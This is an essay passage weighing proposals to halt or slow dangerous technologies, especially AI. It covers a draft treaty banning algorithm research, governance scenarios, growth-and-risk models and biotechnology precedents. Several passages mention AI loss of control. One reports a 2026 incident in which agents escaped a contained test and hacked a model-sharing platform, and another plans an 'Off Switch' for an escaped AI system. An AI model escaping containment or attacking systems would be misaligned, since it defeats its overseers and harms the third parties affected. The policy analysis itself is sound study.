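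He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Because anyone can copy an idea without the mining and refining that uranium requires, he thought the limits had to come before the discovery. He also considered defensive shields, but expected them to come too late or to be as dangerous as the things they defended against.

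Joy doubted that people would recognise the right moment to stop. Engineers would reach these technologies through many small advances, each sensible in itself, and the last one might be easy and sudden. People may not stop even when the last step is large and obvious. When Germany surrendered in 1945, the atomic bomb project lost its original purpose, and some of its physicists thought it should end. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for continuing, and Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum, since the first test was almost ready. This is only one case, but it is a problem for "slow to berth".

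Joy pointed to biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up unilaterally because inventing them would take enormous effort and others could then easily copy them. The treaty that followed in 1972 bans the weapons but allows medical research on dangerous microbes, whereas Joy wanted to limit knowledge itself. He admitted that his three technologies, unlike nuclear technology, don't divide clearly into military and commercial uses, and that inspectors would struggle wherever forbidden work looks like legitimate work.

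He also never said exactly which research should stop. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but after 26 years nobody has built one. A ban on nanotechnology research in 2000 would have prevented no disaster so far, and a broad ban on genetic engineering would have blocked many medical advances. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. It is doubtful that they were inevitable, since governments gave up biological weapons they could have built.

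### A ban on better algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a similar argument about AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want a worldwide ban on the large computing facilities that train AI systems, and they explain on the book's website, in *Why a research ban?*, why the ban should also cover research into better algorithms. They note that a single 2017 paper described the algorithm that made today's language models practical. They don't know whether it will take one more such breakthrough or five before AI systems can do the research that produces smarter AI systems.

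Article VIII of their draft treaty would restrict research on better methods for building frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached), training methods suited to consumer hardware or to computers spread across many sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international agency would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

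Its supporters describe the breadth of the ban differently. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping all AI research and development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a fuller version of the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the limits to be as narrow as possible, with little effect outside AI, but concede that they may have to be fairly broad within it. They are probably right, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may well work for a general one too.

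### Four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Under Light-Touch, companies continue developing AI with little regulation, roughly as in 2025. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

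| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, prefer the halt mainly because they expect loss of control by default. They think that learning to shape the goals of advanced AI may take decades, and that no other scenario reliably provides that much time. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid war and solve the safety problem quickly. The Light-Touch scenario adds the risks of competition between companies and theft of their models. Mutual sabotage lasts only while each side can see what the other is doing.

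The ratings are their own judgements. The ratings also seem to be for a halt that countries have agreed to and are keeping, because "difficult to implement" is listed as a separate drawback and doesn't raise any of the risk ratings. A fairer comparison would include the chance that a halt collapses halfway.

For now, Barnett and Scher ask for much less than a ban. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and to decide later whether to use it. If governments did use it, they would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped. They would then pause the work for months or years, perhaps in the United States alone at first. Finally, they would impose a global moratorium for as long as necessary, which Barnett and Scher say could be centuries.

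### Research as the irreversible step

Bostrom agrees that nobody can withdraw knowledge once it has spread. Supporters of restraint add that each discovery makes the next dangerous step cheaper, so more people can take it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three every year. Their treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 of these chips when the treaty begins, and only the algorithms improve, then at that rate 16 chips could complete an equivalent run in the same time after about eight years.

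| Years after the treaty begins | Chips needed for the same run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 140 |
| 8 | 15 |

After eight years, the run would fit within the limit. Governments could lower the limit, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it worked. Progress can also jump. The transformer, an algorithm from 2017, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would at least have warning if steady progress was weakening the treaty, but they might have none before a jump.

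The same arithmetic shows how effective a research ban would have to be. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a delay of eighty years might well be enough. The 16-chip limit would hold that long only if algorithms improved by no more than about 12% a year, so the ban would have to eliminate roughly nine tenths of current progress. They might consider this achievable, since they guess that making publication illegal would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. But progress may not fall in proportion to the number of researchers if a few exceptional people produce most of it.

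However, a research ban may be less necessary than the table suggests. Barnett and Scher say it is an open question how much progress in algorithms depends on having enough chips for experiments. If it depends heavily on them, limiting chips would also slow research. They also note that new ideas may become harder to find.

People may also recognise the point of no return only after passing it, because nobody can reliably predict how much computation produces a dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues would therefore stop earlier than Bostrom, before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones. This would be much harder, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and models are easy to copy.

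An early line would also be easier to monitor. In 2025, training a leading model took months and more than 100,000 chips, in buildings that satellites can see and that use as much power as a small city. Few people had the necessary skills. In a note to *Article IX*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would have trusted fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research. These counts become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

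Officials have to draw an early line when they know least about where the danger lies, so it will probably forbid a lot of harmless work. Supporters accept this because mistakenly allowing dangerous work may do permanent harm. They apply the option-value argument one stage earlier than Bostrom does.

In the invented example, learning the truth before acting was worth 8.55, because the decision-maker could leave a harmful technology alone. Suppose that the research also teaches other people how to take the step, and that if the technology is harmful, someone takes the step anyway with probability q. The value of doing the research then falls to 8.55 − 4.5q. Waiting without the research, while other people made the technology safer, was worth 7.02, so restraint is better if q is above about a third. For Arrow and Fisher's forest, q was zero, because surveying the species doesn't help anyone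 else log the forest. The argument for restraint depends on a high q and on safety work that can continue without the forbidden research.

### What a halt would allow

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, people could go on using existing AI systems. Companies could still develop specialised ones, such as self-driving cars. The limits on new training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations:

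- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, developers would need approval, accept monitoring and use only approved methods.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model at all.

The highest limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares say its numbers are guesses that need further study.

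Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once safety researchers had spent years solving problems in the field and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are sensible but vague, and the United States and China, which would initially judge whether they had been met, might disagree.

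Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time differently. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say the best plan they can think of is to use biotechnology to make future researchers much more intelligent, so that those researchers have a chance of building superintelligence correctly on the first attempt. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say they expect the problems of managing such people to be tractable if the enhancement is slow and the candidates are visibly altruistic to begin with. This plan would exchange one dangerous technology for another. Joy worried that genetic engineering might divide humanity into unequal species, and changes that people pass on to their children would be hard to reverse.

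### Safety research during a halt

One objection is that a ban would stop the research that could show when it is safe to continue. McAleese points out that many safety experiments need AI models to work on, and that the results may matter less if superintelligence has a different design. Bostrom expects a late burst of safety progress for much the same reason. *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further and claims that safety researchers need larger models, although a commenter on the essay called this suspect.

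*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* provides some evidence on how much safety research needs frontier models. It scores safety papers by how far they depended on AI capabilities. Only 6.5% of the papers from 2023, and 1.9% of those from 2025, depended on frontier models. No theory papers did. But the share rose from 2.7% to 7.3% among the most cited quarter of papers, and better models often made safety techniques more effective or showed the behaviour under study more realistically.

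These figures suggest that a halt would leave most safety researchers with plenty to do, particularly as they could still study existing models that nobody fully understands. They don't show that this work would be enough to make superintelligence safe. The ordinary models that researchers used in 2025 would often have been at the frontier a year or two earlier, and after a halt no newer models would follow. The study also covers only the papers people chose to write, which may not include the ones that safety requires.

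Better AI systems might also do the research themselves. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce compared with advanced AI. He gives safe automation "a real shot" but also finds failure plausible. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. Carlsmith's argument is also strongest when the work has to happen very quickly. A long halt would remove some of the need for automation, because people who have decades can use slower researchers.

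### How long a ban would have to last

Many people alive today would die during those decades. Suppose, as in the simplified model of survival, that each person has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, and that a halt would remove all the risk from AI. For people alive today, a forty-year halt is then worthwhile if the present risk is above 63%, and an eighty-year halt if it is above 86%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is close to 100%, so they could defend even the longer halt without counting future generations. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify action, but on these assumptions it justifies a halt of only about four years. To defend a halt of decades at that level of risk, they need to count future people or give weight to something else, such as consent. Fewer people would die during the halt if the specialised medical AI they want to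 allow made good progress against ageing.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* objects that moratoria on technology tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, while the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963. If this pattern is general, a halt that lasted for decades and ended when the evidence was good enough would be new. It could fail by ending too early or by never ending.

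Restrictions on publishing have also failed in court. *Restricting dangerous research* describes the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm in the 1990s. The State Department classified his source code as a munition and told him to register as an arms dealer. Bernstein sued, and a federal court ruled in his favour on the grounds that code is a form of speech, and AI algorithms are also code. Supporters of restraint prefer the precedent of nuclear weapons research, which American law has kept secret since 1946, but in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested whether this secrecy was constitutional.

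Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that having no halt would be worse, because a handful of people might then control a superintelligence and, through it, everyone else. This reply is weaker than it seems, since those people could keep control only if someone had solved the safety problem, which Scher and colleagues don't expect to happen in time.

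Governments that find this too drastic could still build the Off Switch and leave research alone for now. But they would lose the ability to halt if algorithms improved until ordinary computers were enough to build a dangerous model, or if people had already copied one widely. A government that wanted to keep that ability might therefore have to restrict some publications long before it decided whether to halt.

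## The case for speed at every stage

Bostrom would delay a dangerous technology just before the irreversible step, and supporters of restraint would start the delay earlier. Some economists, politicians and executives think both approaches are too slow. Many of them accept that technology can do permanent harm, but they give more weight to the people who die during a delay. Bostrom counted these deaths for superintelligence, but slowing any useful research causes them too.

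### A year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates what the world would lose if all science paused for a year. He assumes that, after a long lag, a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year, and he credits it with adding about ten weeks to life expectancy. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

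He weighs this against the danger that science will soon let small groups, or even individuals, make viruses deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period after that point the "time of perils", when everyone alive has an additional chance d of dying each year. Pausing science for a year delays the start of that period by a year.

Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. If science isn't paused, the child spends one more year in danger. With probability d the child dies, and the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. But the grandchild also gains from the extra science, by 0.125% of a lifetime's welfare through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The two sides are equal when

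2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which gives a d of about 0.2%. His fuller model lowers the break-even figure to 0.12% a year, equal to nearly 10 million deaths in a population of 8 billion.

Clancy took estimates of d from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks to humanity. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were subject specialists.

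| Forecast | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Implied extra chance of death per year (d) | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Deaths per year at that rate, among 8 billion people | 160,000 | 3.2 million |

Even the specialists' figure for d is only a third of the break-even level. If engineered viruses can kill at most millions of people a year, science should continue.

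Counting the risk of extinction changes the answer. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the specialists' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is far higher, probably over 10,000 years on a rough scaling. But anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the nearby galaxies values the future much more highly than that, so they might not favour speeding up even if they accept the superforecasters' lower risk.

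Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He considers the tournament the best evidence available, and it may be, but only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. Both groups also made their forecasts before most of the recent progress in AI, which Clancy expects to lower the barriers to making bioweapons.

A permanent slowdown differs from the one-year pause in these results. If the time of perils never ends once it begins, halting science forever beforehand would avoid the danger completely, but people would lose another year's gains every year. The specialists' figures imply that the average person would lose about 1.5% of their life by spending all of it in the time of perils. About four years of science would make up for that, so a permanent halt would do more harm than good unless extinction is a serious possibility.

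Suppose that science eventually ends the danger by providing defences. Both groups of forecasters expect the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050. A one-year pause before the time of perils delays both its beginning and its end by a year, so people spend just as long in it. If science permanently ran at half speed, the time of perils would last twice as long. A pause reduces the danger only if something useful continues in the meantime. Clancy gives the example of AI, which companies develop largely outside the academic system and which might produce defences against bioweapons while academic biology stood still.

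### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the argument about the length of the dangerous period general. In their first model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Technology passes through each level once, so the total risk is

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is e^(−cumulative risk). Since speed is in the denominator, getting through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk from that stretch. People living at the time might see the yearly risk climb more quickly and think the acceleration was a mistake, but they would also be leaving the danger behind sooner. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe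 is certain at any speed, and acceleration doesn't change its probability.

Stopping is the worst policy in this model. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

The first model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safer. The second model adds a government that decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so they adopt risky technologies as they arrive. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls as the economy grows. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one too. Faster growth brings forward the time when people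 are rich enough to want safety. It also makes the future more valuable, which is a reason to protect it better today.

For this to work, safety spending must be effective enough that the risk would fall if people kept their living standards constant and spent all further growth on safety. Extra consumption must also lose its value quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly this happens with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a value from the economics literature.

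They illustrate the model with economic growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year, which begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has roughly a 65% chance of surviving. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, a worthwhile gain but a small one compared with many estimates of the risk from superintelligence. Freezing technology for ten years would lower the chance of survival by a similar amount. If safety researchers could use that time to reduce the risk of a single launch from 20% to 19%, they would offset the loss.

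Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy cites research showing that health has taken a growing share of both spending and research, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But this spending mostly protects people from ordinary harms. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the relevant effort, since it leaves out the consumption people forgo because of regulation.

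Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also depends on governments choosing well. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a lack of coordination could prevent the spending on safety. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. A rivalry between great powers could be severe and lasting enough to do that.

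They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress, reducing risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² after t years, while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The first model couldn't represent this case because it treated all technology as a single quantity. The case is realistic if treaties and institutions take as long to build as they always have while laboratories speed up.

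So far the danger has come from living with risky technologies. Speed may not help if the danger comes from introducing them, which is called transition risk. Suppose each new technology is an experiment that might destroy humanity. Never running the experiments is safest. If they will all be run, and each carries the same risk however many others are under way, hurrying only brings the danger forward. If experiments are more dangerous when run close together, hurrying increases the total risk. Good policy can sometimes make hurrying reduce the total risk, because one safeguard may cover many experiments at once. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases protects against outbreaks from every laboratory in a region, although each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

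Superintelligence is mainly a transition risk in Bostrom's models, so this exception covers the case most of the debate is about. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find in their revision that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against waiting a few years before a single launch.

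### How much risk growth can justify

Getting richer sooner may be worth some additional risk even if it never makes anyone safer. The economist Charles Jones calculated how much in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024). In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, so the model favours continuing.

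The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all for either value of γ.

A second model treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. It assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2% and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The row for 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, comes from putting that number into Jones's formula.

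| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The first column poses a problem for supporters of speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires γ to be above 1, because otherwise people never become satisfied enough with their consumption to give some of it up for lasting safety. But the higher γ is, the less extra consumption is worth and the less risk people should take to get it. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

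Longer lives make a much stronger case for speed than greater wealth does. People can become nearly indifferent to more consumption, but an extra year of life keeps its value, and Jones points out that better health and extinction risk can both be measured in lives. If he also lowers the discount rate until future people count for nearly as much as present ones, the acceptable extinction risk rises above 90%, because many generations would enjoy the longer lives. This is surprising because concern for the future usually makes people more cautious. The result depends partly on the assumption, also made in Bostrom's models, that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

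Like Bostrom's first calculation, these cut-offs are based on a choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that they apply only once safety work can't lower the risk further.

### Learning from mistakes

Waiting for safety work is pointless if people can't discover the dangers until they use the technology. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means being able to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation. Their predictions are often wrong, and precautions against an imagined danger use resources that people may need for a real one. When X-rays were new, for example, people worried that men would use them to see through women's clothes,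 but hardly anyone worried about burns or cancer.

Wildavsky particularly disliked rules that forbid a trial until someone has shown it will do no harm. Often only the trial can show this, and the rule may also keep out a new technology that is safer than the one in use. He preferred many small trials by independent people, who would find most errors while they were still small. He also thought that wealth itself made people safer, which is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mechanism.

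Many technologies became safe this way. Engineers learned to build reliable aircraft partly by investigating crashes, because study beforehand could not have taught them everything. For the same reason, slowing every new product would be a mistake.

Trial and error fails when the first error can't be undone, as could be the case with a gene drive or a superintelligence. Wildavsky accepted acting in advance against dangers that people could predict with confidence, but an irreversible step can be worth delaying even when people can only guess at its danger.

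Developers have had recoverable failures too. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a contained test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the incident helped persuade the heads of rival companies to call for a slowdown. Trial and error worked here roughly as Wildavsky hoped. But people could learn from the incident only because the agents did limited damage, and a more capable system might do much more the first time it escaped.

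### Opposition to a slowdown in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of the most capable AI systems. President Trump rejected the idea within days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought the warnings were exaggerated, wanted to keep America's lead over China, and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he called the concerns "a hoax" and questioned why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that might bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium and wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

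David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said he would support companies that slowed down because their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals, and thought fear of lawsuits was another motive. His objection is therefore to a compulsory or coordinated slowdown, and it doesn't address Amodei's worry that one company acting alone would achieve little.

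Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, opposes the slowdown itself. In July he told Axios that "science fiction" fears could slow the adoption of AI and make America less competitive (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). In September CBS News ran an interview with him under the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

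If the risk were zero and stayed there, the optimal delay would be zero in all of the timing models. Huang's conclusion follows from his estimate of zero risk, which few of the people building these systems share. Nvidia also earns more when companies build AI quickly, so if Sacks is right to question the motives of people who want a slowdown, it is fair to question Huang's too.

Huang's position has exceptions. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports his caveat that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. A company that withholds a system until it is safe is pacing its release, even if it hurries through every other step.

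### Slowing one step while the rest grows

Most of these arguments are about slowing technology in general, whereas people who favour pacing usually want to slow only part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that people can often speed up or delay particular technologies in isolation, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any change to the overall speed of research. They also say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

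2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), a commentary for business leaders, draws the bolder conclusion that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This would be true if all the danger came from remaining at the present level of technology, but it doesn't apply to a danger that begins only when somebody takes a particular step.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that people could spend a larger share of their resources on safety while growth continued at the same rate. Risk would then peak at a lower level, and nobody would have to rush through the period of peak risk. The commenter also doubted that rushing would make sense if the peak were very high, as it might be for AI. If society can still become richer while delaying the most dangerous step, it gets much of the benefit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute to growth.

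AI is a harder case than gene drives because it might produce most of the growth. On Jones's figures, incomes grow by 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, so a one-year delay would leave people about 8% poorer at every later date. If AI also halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, about one person in 200 would die during the delay who would have survived that year after a successful launch. Counting only those deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of the launch by more than about half a percentage point.

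## Whether research can be kept apart from the dangerous step

A society can delay the most dangerous step and still get most of the benefits of growth only if that step is separate from the research around it. Arrow and Fisher's surveyors could study the redwoods without felling any. Biologists and climate scientists have had to draw lines where research and the dangerous step are harder to separate, and five of their attempts give some idea of what might happen when AI developers try.

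### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a harmless strain might acquire a dangerous gene and leave the laboratory inside a worker. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off further research with his recombinant DNA after a colleague objected, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

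Berg then chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that asked other scientists to wait too. Its letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), called for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself. The committee asked only for careful thought about other work with animal DNA, and most of molecular biology carried on as before. The eleven signatories admitted they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed.

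The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The safest experiments required lab coats and no eating at the bench, while the most dangerous required air locks, showers and filtered air. Standards would start high and change as people learned more. The scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

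They also proposed weakening the bacteria so that the strains could be used in the laboratory but would hardly survive anywhere else. The rules that followed set a standard of about one survivor in 100 million for these strains. Escaped bacteria that die out do no lasting harm, so the weakened strains made an ordinary laboratory accident less likely to become the irreversible step.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six classes of experiment that the guidelines still banned. One was the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA, even a useful one. Researchers could do nearly everything else under some combination of physical and biological containment, and NIH would review the rules at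 least once a year.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference ends most of the moratorium |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines, with six deferred classes |
| December 1978 | Looser guidelines, with a procedure for changing them |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments using the standard laboratory strain, the host in about 80% of studies |
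| July 1981 | Exemption for research with that strain |
| April 1982 | Rules still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments |

The later dates come from *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. Members of Congress had introduced several bills to regulate the research, including one that would have stopped all of it until the risk was assessed, but none became law. NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding funding. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

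Within a few years researchers had concluded that the dangers were minimal. They learned this without anyone releasing a dangerous organism, and it is the kind of learning that makes waiting valuable in the invented example. But because the organisms turned out to be harmless, nobody found out whether the containment would have held a harmful one. The case is better evidence that scientists can stop research and resume it in stages than that they can safely do research that could cause a catastrophe.

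It was also an easy time to stop. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the techniques had no practical application yet, so a pause delayed no products. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is the idea that scientists can govern themselves, more than its specific rules. The rules have lasted fairly well too. The NIH guidelines are still in force in late 2026, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk work. Comments are due by 19 October.

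### Making viruses easier to spread

The concern at Asilomar was that an experiment might produce something dangerous by accident. Some virologists deliberately alter a virus to find out what would allow it to spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to improve surveillance and vaccines. This work is usually called gain-of-function research. The experiment itself may create a more dangerous virus, and a leak or publication of the method could then be irreversible.

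In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both group leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such work. They wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments consider the rules.

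The pause lasted a year, during which flu surveillance, vaccine research and publication continued. The advisory board changed its mind about revised versions of the papers in March 2012, and both appeared in full by the end of June, while the laboratories were still paused. The researchers had therefore stopped the experiments that could let a virus escape from a laboratory, but had not stopped dangerous information from spreading through journals. They learned a good deal about public opinion during the pause but very little about the viruses. In January 2013 they lifted it for countries that had settled their rules.

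The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which had received exceptions. During the pause, officials commissioned a long study of the research's risks and benefits. They ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department began to review the most worrying proposals one by one.

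A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), ended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, but they took more than 14 months.

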